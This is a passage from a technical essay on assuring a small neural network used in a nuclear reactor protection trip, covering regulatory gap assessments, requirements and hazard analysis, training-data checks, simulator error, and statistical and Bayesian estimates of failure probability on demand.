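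For a model as small as the margin network, the best option may be to discard the weights and retrain the supplier's design on data whose origin the plant can document. This would take a modest amount of computing and give the plant a complete production record. Retraining is less realistic for a large image model, and even for the small one the plant would need suitable data.

ONR's 2021 study recommends principles for when an assessor needs access to a product's internal details and what could make up for a lack of access. Adelard saw no conflict between "black box" products and the rule that a plant's operating company must be an "intelligent customer", able to specify, supervise and accept the work it buys. But the company must also understand what its safety systems can and can't do, and that understanding is much harder to show for a model with no history.

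### Attempts to adapt the standards

Some researchers have tried to adapt the nuclear software process to machine learning. In *Verification strategy for artificial intelligence components*, Park, Kim and Koo (2023) start from nuclear software guidelines and propose two sets of activities for AI in I&C systems, one to verify the development process and one to test the component's functions. They hope this strategy will give engineers, plant operators and regulators a basis for agreement. Khurmi, Harvel and Sankaranarayanan (2024) presented another proposal, *A Proposed Verification and Validation Method for Machine Learning in Nuclear Applications*, at the Pacific Basin Nuclear Conference.

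Al Rashdan and colleagues compare image models with most of the relevant safety requirements for digital I&C, from design control to hardware quality, using two applications as examples. One reads analogue gauges from an oblique angle, and the other monitors a video feed for fire, a job otherwise done by people. They assume the worst case, in which the model replaces a safety-related system. Because the applications mainly provide context, the study shows where the requirements cause difficulty but doesn't demonstrate that a model can satisfy them. They also warn against using the study as a guideline.

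### The US gap assessment

The NRC commissioned a broader review from the Southwest Research Institute, which reported in October 2024. The institute examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the NRC's rules. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave adequate guidance for evaluating it. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

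Three categories of guides are directly relevant to the margin network. Guidance on special computations was generally insufficient for judging calculations made with AI. Guidance on testing before and during a plant's start-up may need additional tests for AI, including tests of software malfunction and fail-safe design. Guidance on safety-related software was adequate for AI but may need a supplement. The other categories were manual actions assumed in the guides, control-room habitability under autonomous operation, periodic testing and monitoring (which had the most guides), radiation safety support, and a miscellaneous category that included training and human factors.

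The regulations conflict with AI mainly where they assume that a person will act. Most do not prescribe a calculation method, but those for modelling emergency core cooling and fracture toughness call for physics-based models.

The NRC calls its framework "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that may need clarification. That description is reasonable because the rules are flexible enough to admit a trained model, but it is less reassuring to a developer who has to produce the evidence. A guide can permit a network and call for thorough code review without helping the developer decide what to do about 121 numbers that no reviewer can interpret.

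The institute recommended general guides on shared problems instead of adding remarks about AI to every affected guide. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* lists data quality, systematic testing and fail-safe design among the topics. At that workshop, industry representatives asked the NRC to consider "sandboxes", in which companies and the regulator could work through safety-related applications together.

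An NRC working group then considered what form new guidance should take. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported its preferences that September:

| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| A technical report in the NRC's NUREG series | Revising existing guides one by one |
| A research information letter | Relying on consensus AI standards |
| Interim staff guidance | Keeping the present rules and guidance |
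| A desk guide for NRC staff | Starting a new rulemaking |
| One regulatory guide for all uses of AI | |

The working group wanted the form to suit each subject area, beginning with areas where AI would affect regulated work soonest. Its doubts about consensus standards are understandable, because the gap assessment found that existing AI standards from professional societies don't readily address the gaps. Dennis also acknowledged that without guidance, neither an applicant nor a reviewer can easily tell whether a submission is complete.

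### What followed in 2026

The NRC had already begun to rehearse a review. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories to prepare and evaluate a mock submission of an AI safety application. The agendas for the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* list its subject as condition monitoring, which uses plant data to judge the health of equipment. A review of the draft report was on the agenda for 12 March 2026.

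Dennis had said that a research information letter on the exercise would offer ways to evaluate various uses. The letter was not among the five titles in the NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) when the agency updated the list on 27 August.

Slides from the NRC (2026), dated 19 May, also list a February 2026 report on applying a risk-informed graded approach to advanced monitoring programmes and an earlier study of machine learning for monitoring recirculation pumps in boiling water reactors. Condition monitoring is a sensible place for a regulator to begin because people usually have time to question an output. An applicant with a learned trip function would have much less material to draw on. The working group's most practical advice is to share draft reports and meet the NRC before applying, which would at least let both sides agree on what evidence the submission should contain.

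## Checking the requirements and the training data

A submission for the margin network would start with its requirements, because every later check compares the network with them. Engineers who assess conventional software assume that a specification gives the correct behaviour for every input. Adelard points out that a developer who had such a specification for a learned model could probably write ordinary software instead. In practice the developer writes a general requirement and collects examples, which determine whatever the requirement leaves open. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to show that learned models are safe, therefore treats the data as an encoding of the requirements.

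The margin network's main requirement can be stated in one sentence: near the trip limit, the estimate must be less than 0.1 above the true ratio. An engineer can check this directly only at the combinations of pressure, temperature, flow and power where laboratories have measured the critical heat flux, because nobody can calculate the true ratio exactly for an arbitrary combination.

### The part that can be written down

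Adelard warns that a learned model will fail any requirement written in absolutes, since it won't be accurate for every possible input. A usable requirement gives the range of inputs and the acceptable performance, which can differ between operating regions and between types of error. For the margin network, with invented values, it might look like this:

| Requirement | Invented value |
|---|---|
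| Input range | Pressure from 125 to 170 bar and flow from 60% to 110% of normal, with similar ranges for temperature and power |
| Output limits | A ratio between 0 and 10 |
| Response time | A new estimate within 50 milliseconds of new inputs |
| Monotonic relation | If power rises and the other inputs stay the same, the estimate never rises |
| Failed sensor | A transmitter current below 3.8 mA or above 20.5 mA makes the channel signal a trip |
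| Allowed error, true ratio up to 1.5 | Less than 0.1 too high |
| Allowed error, true ratio above 1.5 | At most 0.2 in either direction |

The monotonic relation comes from physics. More power raises the actual heat flux, and it also heats the water along the fuel, which lowers the critical heat flux. Both changes reduce the ratio of critical to actual heat flux. Pressure is poorly suited to such a rule because raising it can increase or decrease the critical heat flux, depending on the other conditions.

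Ordinary software can apply the rule for failed sensors before the network runs. A dead transmitter gives 0 mA, which the scaling software would turn into 90 bar, a pressure far outside the network's input range. A transmitter stuck at 13 mA is harder to catch because that is its normal reading. The requirement therefore also has to cover plausible but wrong readings, perhaps through a comparison with the other three channels.

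All of these rules are worth checking, but only the last two concern accuracy. A network that returned twice the true ratio, capped at 10, could satisfy all the others.

### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Analysts can't find every missing requirement by studying the network, because some hazards start outside it. Adelard outlines a four-phase hazard analysis that begins by defining the system's boundary. A boundary drawn around the technology alone would exclude the people who calibrate the transmitters, supply the fuel and prepare the data.

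Next, the analysts model the system from several viewpoints, such as its architecture, its operators' tasks and its supply chain. They then apply guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other" to the parts of each model and the information that passes between them, as chemical engineers do in a hazard and operability study. In the final phase they decide which risks are acceptable and what should cause them to repeat the analysis.

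Applying "more" to the network's output reveals the obvious hazard of an overestimated margin. The analysts can find a less obvious hazard by applying "other" to the fuel supply. Suppose the plant loads fuel with a different design of spacer grid, the frame that holds the rods apart. The grid affects the flow around the rods and can change the critical heat flux, but the network's four inputs stay the same. No test on the old fuel would reveal the error. The analysts could add a requirement that limits the network to named fuel designs, and the plant would have to check compliance at every refuelling.

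The analysis is less useful inside the network. In a conventional system, analysts can often trace a faulty input through the software to its effect. Adelard considers this infeasible for complex learned models and suggests treating their failures as random, even though they are systematic in principle. A diagram of how the trip could fail would then show the network as a single box marked "overestimates the margin", and the probability of that failure would have to be estimated by testing.

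### Checking the data

If training examples fill gaps in the requirements, someone has to verify the examples as carefully as a written specification. Adelard proposes that a data set should be relevant to the application, trustworthy, and sufficient in quantity and coverage.

The NRC's public database of critical heat flux experiments, for example, contains 24,579 measurements from 59 sources, collected over about 60 years. All come from vertical tubes with uniform heating, so their relevance to a reactor, where water flows between bundles of rods, needs separate justification.

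The answers attached to the training examples, called labels, need checking too. Here the labels are measurements of critical heat flux. In *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, the specification for a Nuclear Energy Agency exercise, Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024) caution that the uncertainty in these measurements can be significant. If one laboratory's values are all 5% too high, a network trained on them will tend to predict values 5% too high in the same conditions. Test data from that laboratory would have the same error and so wouldn't reveal it.

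Physics can reveal some faulty records. In a heated tube, the energy gained by the water must equal the heat supplied, so an engineer can calculate how much steam should leave the tube and compare the result with the record. Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) made this check in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* and found limited disagreement, which could come from measurement errors or old tables of water properties. They trained their models on the calculated values. They also removed 258 records with physically doubtful inlet conditions because the original sources were unclear about how they had obtained those conditions.

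Plant records need a similar check against calibration history. Suppose technicians find that a pressure transmitter reads 3 bar too high, but it was correct a year earlier. Every record from that year contains an error between 0 and 3 bar, and nobody knows how quickly it grew. The developer could leave the year out, or train on it and widen the allowance for the error. The training data still needs some drifting readings, because the installed network will receive them too. Adelard expects the data to cover noise, drift and failed sensors as well as accident conditions.

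To assess coverage, the developer should check combinations of inputs as well as each input's range. A data set might include low pressure and low flow but never both at once, and an accident could produce that combination.

### Random splits of plant records

Ashmore and colleagues describe verification data that is produced independently of the training data and may include cases chosen to test something specific. A common shortcut is to set aside some of the records at random. This works badly for plant records because they form a time series, in which each record is almost the same as the one before.

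Suppose a reactor's power falls steadily from 100% to 70% over ten minutes and the plant records data once a second. The transient produces 600 records, and consecutive records differ by 0.05% of full power. A random split that puts 80% of them in the training set leaves about 120 for testing. The chance that both neighbours of a test record are also in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. So about 96% of the test records have a near-copy in the training set, taken one second earlier or later.

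A program that only stored the training records and returned the answer from the closest one would do very well on this test, but it might be useless in the next transient. Engineers call this problem data leakage, because the training data contains information about the test answers.

The remedy is to split the data by event. With 50 recorded transients, the developer could train on 40 and test on the other 10. Recordings of one transient from all four channels must go in the same set, and so must simulator runs that differ only slightly in their starting conditions. The developer should also set the test events aside before tuning the model. For a reactor whose behaviour changes from one fuel load to the next, it may be better to hold out a whole operating cycle, as Wu and colleagues did with the SAFARI-1 data.

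Splitting by event also gives a more accurate count of the evidence. Ten ten-minute transients sampled once per second contain 6,000 records but at most ten independent cases, which matters when calculating how many tests a reliability claim needs.

### Accident data and simulators

A plant's records will contain few or no serious accidents. Adelard considers real data from the intended application the most convincing, but suggests adding extra examples of dangerous events to the training data, such as different kinds of leak for a leak detector. For most reactor accidents, those examples have to come from a simulator.

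A simulator can produce thousands of accidents with different break sizes, power levels and equipment failures. It can also supply the true margin for each one, but only as its own equations define it. The network's real error is therefore the sum of two parts:

network's estimate − true ratio = (network's estimate − simulator's ratio) + (simulator's ratio − true ratio)

A test on simulator data measures only the difference between the network's output and the simulator's. Suppose the simulator calculates a ratio of 1.32, the network returns 1.33 and the true ratio is 1.17. The test shows an error of 0.01, but the real error is 0.16, and the network fails to trip the reactor. More simulator runs wouldn't reveal this error, since they contain the same mistake.

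To estimate the second part, engineers have to compare the simulator with measurements. They can give the simulator the starting conditions and operator actions from a recorded plant event, such as a planned power reduction or the loss of a pump, and compare the calculated pressures, temperatures and flows with the recorded ones. They can also run the network on both sets of signals. If its estimates differ between the two sets, the simulated signals may lack noise or delays found in the plant.

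Engineers can't fully check the margin against plant events, though, because no plant sensor measures it and operators never deliberately let the fuel reach the critical heat flux. Engineers instead measure that flux in a test rig, where they electrically heat a bundle of rods until steam blankets one of them. The test bundle is smaller than a reactor's, so some of the difference between simulator and plant remains a matter of judgement.

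The rig data must also be independent of the simulator. Many simulators contain coefficients that engineers adjusted to match experiments, and a good match with those experiments proves little. One such coefficient sets how strongly water mixes between neighbouring channels in a bundle. When Furlong and colleagues varied it alone in a simulated bundle, the calculated margin at the critical point changed by more than 45%. The original report on their bundle data recommended the value that gave the best match to measured critical heat fluxes when used with one particular formula. That value could compensate for faults in the formula, so Furlong and colleagues chose a method based on mixing experiments instead.

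### Accuracy inside and outside the training range

The Nuclear Energy Agency's benchmark on critical heat flux tested how well learned models perform in unfamiliar conditions. Participants trained their models on the public tube database, then predicted 560 "blind" measurements whose values the organisers had withheld. About 250 of these lay outside the range of the public data. The benchmark compared the models with a standard lookup table from 2006, which engineers had built from the same public data. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025) presented the results under the same title as the specification.

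| Test data | Errors of the best models |
|---|---|
| Public data, including training examples | Three to five times lower than the lookup table's |
| Blind data within the public range | Two to three times lower |
| Blind data from tubes wider than 16 mm | Up to two times lower |
| Blind data with a mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²s | No comparison possible with the table |

These ratios understate the loss of accuracy, because the lookup table can also become less accurate outside the range. Le Corre and colleagues report significant degradation there, which for the wider tubes was greater among neural networks than among models built from decision trees. When the organisers asked for predictions with one input varied and the others fixed, the models disagreed widely wherever there were no measurements, even inside the overall range.

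Furlong and colleagues give error percentages for a larger change, from tubes to rod bundles. They took six machine-learning models trained only on tubes, installed them in CTF, a program that calculates the flow between fuel rods, and compared their predictions with 4,863 bundle experiments. The "hybrid" models correct the output of an older method, such as the lookup table. The "semilocal" models also use the heated length of the channel, which the "local" ones leave out.

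| Method | Median error on held-out tube data | Median error on rod bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.86% | 23.47% |
| Hybrid lookup table, local | 6.92% | 15.46% |
| Hybrid lookup table, semilocal | 5.05% | 21.76% |
| Neural network alone, semilocal | 5.43% | 18.33% |

The model that was most accurate on tubes ranked fifth of the six on bundles. A developer who chose a model by its score on held-out tube data would have picked the wrong one for a reactor. The bundle errors include CTF's errors in calculating the local flow, so not all of the increase comes from the learned models. CTF failed to reach a solution in another 72 cases, mostly at low flow, so the results are less complete there.

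Only 67.0% of the bundle conditions fell within the range of the tube data for every input. A stricter check uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the training points. For the local models, 48.7% of the bundle conditions lay inside it. Nearly a fifth of the bundle conditions would therefore have passed a check on each input separately, even though their combination of inputs lay outside the hull.

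The held-out tube data were much closer to the training data than the bundle data were. With the inputs on a common scale, the typical distance from one tube measurement to its nearest neighbour was 0.024, compared with 0.692 from a bundle condition to the nearest tube measurement, about 29 times as far. Furlong and colleagues had split the tube data at random, which probably helps explain the low errors on tubes. The input "diameter" is also defined differently in the two datasets, which a range check can't detect. In the tube data it is the width of the tube, but in the bundle data it is calculated from the shape of the channel between the rods.

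The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. All the methods tended to underestimate the critical heat flux in bundles, which would make a reactor trip early. But *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (Furlong, Salko and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of eight bundle tests, found that its best model overestimated the critical heat flux in six of them. The model's mean error was 1.30% because positive and negative errors partly cancelled. Its mean absolute error was 6.4%, and its largest overestimate was 13.5%. In the margin channel, an overestimate of that size would turn a true ratio of 1.15 into 1.305, just enough to prevent a trip.

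The older general-purpose methods were mostly less accurate than the learned models on bundles, so none of this favours them. According to the benchmark's specification, reactor design and safety analysis still depend on formulas fitted to tests of a specific design over a limited range. The developer of the margin network should probably also fit it to a specific design, training on bundle tests of the plant's own fuel and holding out whole test series. The requirements should then limit the network's inputs to the combinations of conditions that those tests covered, with a conventional trip for everything else.

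## Testing the model and estimating its failure probability

Suppose the developer has trained the margin network on bundle tests of the plant's own fuel and measured a small error on the held-out test series. The claim, however, is that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 0.001, so the developer has to count failures over demands. Each test is a whole simulated demand, such as a pump trip or a small leak. The network passes if its estimate falls below 1.3 before the true ratio reaches 1.2.

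### How many tests without a failure

If the network's pfd is p, it passes one test with probability 1−p and n independent tests in a row with probability (1−p)ⁿ. With a pfd of 0.001 it would pass 1,000 tests in a row 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. The assessor needs enough tests that a network with a pfd of p or worse would rarely pass them all. For a confidence of C, the chance of that must be no more than 1−C:

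(1−p)ⁿ ≤ 1−C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of tests, which the developer rounds up:

n = ln(1−C) / ln(1−p)

| Claimed pfd | Confidence | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 46,050 |

Lowering the upper bound on the failure probability by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

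The 95% confidence means that a network with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 or worse had at most a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this network's pfd is below 0.001, because that probability also depends on how likely such a pfd was before testing.

If the network fails once, the developer can still make the claim with more tests, but only if they chose this plan in advance. The chance of at most one failure in n tests is (1−p)ⁿ + np(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% at about 4,740 tests when the pfd, p, is 0.001. If the developer instead plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4,740, a network with a pfd of 0.001 can pass at either point, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Engineers normally allow no failures for nuclear protection software. If a test fails, they correct the fault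 and start the count again.

### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if engineers draw the tests from the demand profile, the probability distribution of conditions in which demands occur. Suppose one demand in ten is a leak, and the network fails on one leak in a hundred and on no other demand. Its pfd is 0.001, and 2,995 tests drawn from the demand profile would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. If only one test in a hundred is a leak, the network has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995.

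Demands are too rare for anyone to know the exact proportion of each kind, but tests can still bound the probability of failure on demand (pfd) if the error in the assumed proportions is limited. If no kind of demand is more than twice as common in the plant as in the tests, the real pfd is at most twice the tested one, so a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.002. No such factor exists if the tests leave out a kind of demand that occurs in the plant.

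The tests must also be independent. An assessor with a simulator can easily vary the starting power and temperature of thirty transients a hundred times each and report three thousand passes. But a network that handles one version of a pump trip will probably handle the other ninety-nine, so the assessor may have learned little more than from thirty tests. Thirty passes support a pfd of only 0.095 at 95% confidence, nearly a hundred times the claimed value.

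*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which this effect is easy to calculate from two parameters, the pfd and the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the second parameter is 0.99, failures come in runs of a hundred on average, and a network with a pfd of 0.001 has a 97% chance of passing 2,995 tests, compared with 5% if the tests were independent. If the second parameter is 1, the software either passes every test or fails every test, so tests after the first add no confidence.

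They also considered an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but puts a 5% probability on positive correlation, in which passes cluster together. As failure-free tests accumulated, this assessor's worst-case confidence in a pfd of 0.0001 rose to a maximum and then fell towards zero. Tests that are too easy, or failures that nobody can see, would explain a very long failure-free run as well as good software would. Allowing for negative correlation, in which failures and passes alternate more than chance would suggest, made no noticeable difference.

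There is evidence of such clustering in learned models. ONR's 2021 study examined published results for a program that tracks people in video. Across all the images, the program missed about 24% of the people present. If these misses were independent from one image to the next, it would rarely lose anyone for long. Yet it lost about 22% of people for more than four fifths of their time on camera, which suggests that it kept missing the same people. Similarly, a network that misjudges one slow leak may misjudge every slow leak.

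The best protection is to sample each demand independently, with its own event type, size, location, starting power and equipment faults, and to count each group of near-identical runs as one test.

Someone also has to check each result against a correct reference. If the reference reveals only half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many tests to support the same claim. A reference that has the same errors as the network, such as the simulator that generated its training examples, may reveal none of the failures.

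The test result applies only to one set of weights. If a developer retrains the network after a failure, the new network has no test history. Testing many candidates is also misleading, because one may pass by chance. If twenty networks each have a pfd of 0.001 and each is run on its own set of 2,995 tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer should choose the final network using other data and run the statistical test only on that network.

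### The limits argued in 1993

Stronger claims soon require an impractical number of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered what an assessor can infer from failure-free operation alone. If the assessor starts with no useful belief about the failure rate, and the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀+t). Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and an assessor would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before expecting even odds of a billion more.

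Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered flight software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

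These arguments don't rule out a claim of 0.001 per demand. Flight software handles new inputs many times a second, but a protection system may face only one demand a year, and a simulator can produce demands much faster than that. Butler and Finelli calculated that if inputs arrived once a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their 10⁻⁹ target would drop to 16 days. They set such systems aside because few real-time systems work this way, and they cautioned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

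If each simulated reactor transient takes ten minutes, one computer would need 32 days to run 4,603 transients and about 320 days to run 46,050. Both are manageable with several computers. Demonstrating a pfd of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would take about 88,000 years of computing. The lowest pfd that testing could practically demonstrate for the margin network is therefore around 0.0001, and testers may run out of independent, realistic transients before they run out of computing time.

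Both papers also examined whether engineers could shorten testing by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing the first six bugs cut a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. They extrapolated this trend and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining faults take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

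Extrapolation is even harder to defend for a trained model. Most extrapolation methods assume that each repair succeeds, or that occasional setbacks average out, but a retrained network may be worse than the one it replaces.

### Nuclear protection software and Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in England, has two protection systems. Salako and Zhao give a target pfd of 0.001 for the primary system, which uses software, and 0.0001 for the secondary system, which is hardwired. The primary system's target is the same as the margin network's, so by the formula, demonstrating it at 99% confidence would take 4,603 failure-free tests. For a pfd of 0.0001, Salako and Zhao give a range of 10,000 to 100,000 tests.

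This division of work lowers the reliability required of the software. If the two systems failed independently, they would both fail in one demand in ten million, a rate that no test programme could demonstrate for a single system. Littlewood and Strigini explain why the assumption of independence needs care even when separate teams build the two versions. Some demands are harder than others, so a demand on which one version fails is more likely to be a hard one, and the other version is then more likely to fail on it too.

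According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508, which is not specific to nuclear plants, recommends statistical testing and highly recommends it for validating software at the most demanding level, but notes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A plant may not have the whole system available for thousands of tests. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound for a system from failure-free tests of its components. A cruder method is to bound each part and add the results. For example, if the margin network and the software around it each pass 3,688 tests without a failure, the assessor can claim with 97.5% confidence that each has a pfd of at most 0.001, and with 95% confidence that the two together have a pfd of at most 0.002. This works only if every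 failure of the whole shows up as a failure of one of the parts. A mismatch of units between the parts would not show up this way.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculations so far leave out what the assessor knew before testing. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of the pfd, and uses the test results to update it. If every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, 4,602 passes, one fewer than the classical formula requires, give a 99% probability that the pfd is below 0.001.

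The uniform prior is a strong assumption, although it looks neutral. Before the first test, it gives a 99.9% probability that the pfd is worse than 0.001. Few assessors could defend that figure, or any other complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that evidence supports, and the method then finds the prior consistent with them that gives the worst result.

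The simplest belief is a probability θ that the software is free of faults, so that its pfd is zero. The assessor says nothing about the remaining 1−θ. After n tests without a failure, the expected pfd is

E[x(1−x)ⁿ] / E[(1−x)ⁿ]

where x is the unknown pfd and E is the average over the prior. Fault-free software adds nothing to the top line and θ to the bottom line. The rest of the prior adds most to the top when it all sits at the value of x that makes x(1−x)ⁿ largest. This value is 1/(n+1), and the product there is slightly less than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. So

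expected pfd ≤ (1−θ) / (θen)

With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 tests, the expected pfd is at most 0.00004. The calculation is pessimistic because it assigns all the doubt to a pfd of about 0.001, which is high enough to matter but still leaves a fair chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

| Prior confidence θ that the pfd is zero | Expected pfd after 1,000 passes, at most | Passes for an expected pfd of 0.001 |
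|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00004 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 368 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 3,311 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | about 36,400 |

At θ = 0.9 the bound depends mostly on the prior. Even if the 1,000 tests amount to only thirty independent ones, the bound is still about 0.0014. The test programme therefore adds little for an assessor who accepts θ = 0.9, and an assessor who doubts that value should look closely at where it came from.

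A single failure removes this benefit. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) studied this form of prior, which specifies only a probability that the software is fault-free. After a failure the software can't be fault-free, and the rest of the prior allows a pfd close to 1. The worst-case probability of surviving future demands is then zero, however many tests the software has passed.

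### Whether a trained model could be free of faults

The margin network can make imperfect estimates and still be free of faults, with a pfd of zero, as long as no demand in the profile produces an error large enough to count as a failure. Near the trip limit, that means an overestimate of about 8%. This is possible for a smooth function of four inputs, but an assessor needs a reason to give it a probability of 90%.

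The developer's record could be one reason to believe that a network is fault-free. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded all n times and nothing else is known, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n+1)/(n+2). Eight fault-free networks in a row would justify a probability of 0.9 that the next is fault-free. But a past network that hasn't failed yet may still contain faults, and success with one fuel design may be weak evidence about a network for another. Learned models also have no history in reactor protection, so there are no successes to count.

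Compliance with standards might supply the confidence instead. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposes a theory that standards give confidence that software has no faults, and that this confidence supports a conservative prediction of failure-free operation. He proposed to test the theory by experiment. Compliance is even harder to translate into confidence for a trained model, because code review and structural coverage provide almost no information about the weights.

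A mathematical proof could do better if it showed that the network's output stays close to a trusted formula's at every input. The assessor's θ would then depend on confidence in the formula. That is a reasonable basis for a claim, but an assessor could ask why the plant doesn't use the formula instead.

Models trained on tube data made large errors on rod bundles, which is direct evidence against a high θ for models used outside their training conditions. Training on the plant's own fuel should help, though the bundle tests must determine by how much. On present evidence, θ = 0.9 looks indefensible for the margin network. A value near 0.1 might be arguable, and at that value the method needs about as many tests as the plain formula does for 95% confidence.

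Assessors can use weaker beliefs. ONR's 2021 study, which proposes the method for learned systems, describes a prior that combines a confidence θ that the failure rate is below some small value with a lower bound on that rate. Salako and Zhao give the example of 90% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.001, based partly on the developer having had to meet a demanding level of IEC 61508. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the margin network's pfd is at most 0.0001. After 1,000 passed tests, the same kind of calculation limits the expected pfd to about 0.00015. More tests can't bring the limit below 0.0001, because the assessor gave no reason to expect a lower pfd.

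A conservative assessment requires more testing when there is less prior information. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares two assessors. One uses a full uniform prior over the software's probability of failure on demand. The other states only the probabilities of three ranges, divided at 0.000001 and 0.0001, and these match the uniform prior. Both assessors want a 99% probability that the software will handle the next 46 demands correctly.

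| Failures seen | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, three ranges only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| One | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| Two | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The numbers of demands in the first column depend largely on the shape of a curve that nobody justified. If that shape is not assumed, the same claim takes ten times as many tests. The results also depend on where the assessor divides the ranges. If the upper division is at 0.0003 instead of 0.0001, no number of passes after a single failure can support the claim.

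The calculation still counts a failure after an attempted repair. Salako and Muhammad follow earlier work which found that discarding the record and starting again can be less cautious than keeping it and assuming the repair changed nothing. Keeping the record is a useful check for a retrained network, but it doesn't replace a new set of tests, because retraining may have made the network worse.

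ONR's study recommends conservative Bayesian inference for its "absolute conservatism". Salako and Muhammad dispute that the conservatism is absolute, and they seem to be right. The most conservative prior for one question, such as the chance of surviving the next 46 demands, isn't the most conservative for another, such as whether the probability of failure on demand is below 0.001. The answer is also conservative only within the chosen statistical model, and the usual model assumes that tests are independent.

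### The regulators' statement on failure probability

CNSC, ONR and NRC stated in 2024 that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They added that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone can't give any significant assurance of their safety, because the number of internal states grows too fast.

Taken literally, this is too strong for a small network with fixed weights. The formula for n depends on the pfd and the confidence, not on the number of internal states, so n is the same for 121 trained parameters as for 121 million. ONR had also received a description of conservative Bayesian inference for learned systems three years earlier. The regulators' further point, that test results soon go out of date if a system keeps adapting, doesn't apply when the weights are fixed.

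Complexity matters because it makes the demand profile harder to specify. Engineers can describe how four plant measurements move during a leak and draw thousands of test cases from that description, but nobody can specify the distribution of everything a camera might see in a smoke-filled room. The number of test images a model passes therefore has no clear connection with its probability of failure on demand.

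The regulators' position is easier to defend if they mean a probability that includes doubt about the assumptions. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the profile and the reference are sound, and thinks the pfd could be 0.1 if they aren't. That 5% doubt adds 0.005 to the expected pfd, which is five times the target, and another 40,000 tests on the same simulator wouldn't reduce it. Salako and Zhao show how to include doubt about independence, but the assessor has to rely on judgement to account for an unknown kind of accident or a mistake shared with the simulator. Adelard suggests treating the network's failures as random, which makes the calculation possible, but the assessor still needs a sound profile.

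Statistical testing works better for unnecessary trips. The claim is at most one unnecessary trip in ten years, and about thirty reactor-years without one would support it at 95% confidence. Three similar reactors with ten years of unused records each would provide enough data, and a developer can replay those records through the network much faster than real time. The records come from the conditions the network will meet in operation. The developer only has to confirm that the reactor didn't need to trip, so no simulator is needed to calculate the true margin.

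A low overall probability of failure on demand (pfd) can hide failures in the most serious accidents, because it weights each demand by how often it occurs and ignores how much harm a failure would do. Suppose large breaks make up one demand in 10,000, and a network fails in all of them but handles every other demand correctly. Its pfd is 0.0001, which is within a target of 0.001. Supporting that target at 99% confidence takes 4,603 tests without a failure, and the network would pass them 63% of the time, because that is how often tests drawn from the correct profile would include no large breaks. The safety claim therefore needs a separate pfd limit for each serious kind of accident. To support a limit of 0.01 for large breaks at 95% confidence, the developer would have to run 299 independent large-break tests without a failure.

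## Proving properties over part of the input range

A test shows what the margin network does at one set of inputs, while formal verification can cover every set of inputs in a continuous range, including combinations that nobody has simulated. The engineer states a property, such as "the estimate is at most 10 for all inputs in the specified range". A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, a set of inputs in that range that breaks the property.

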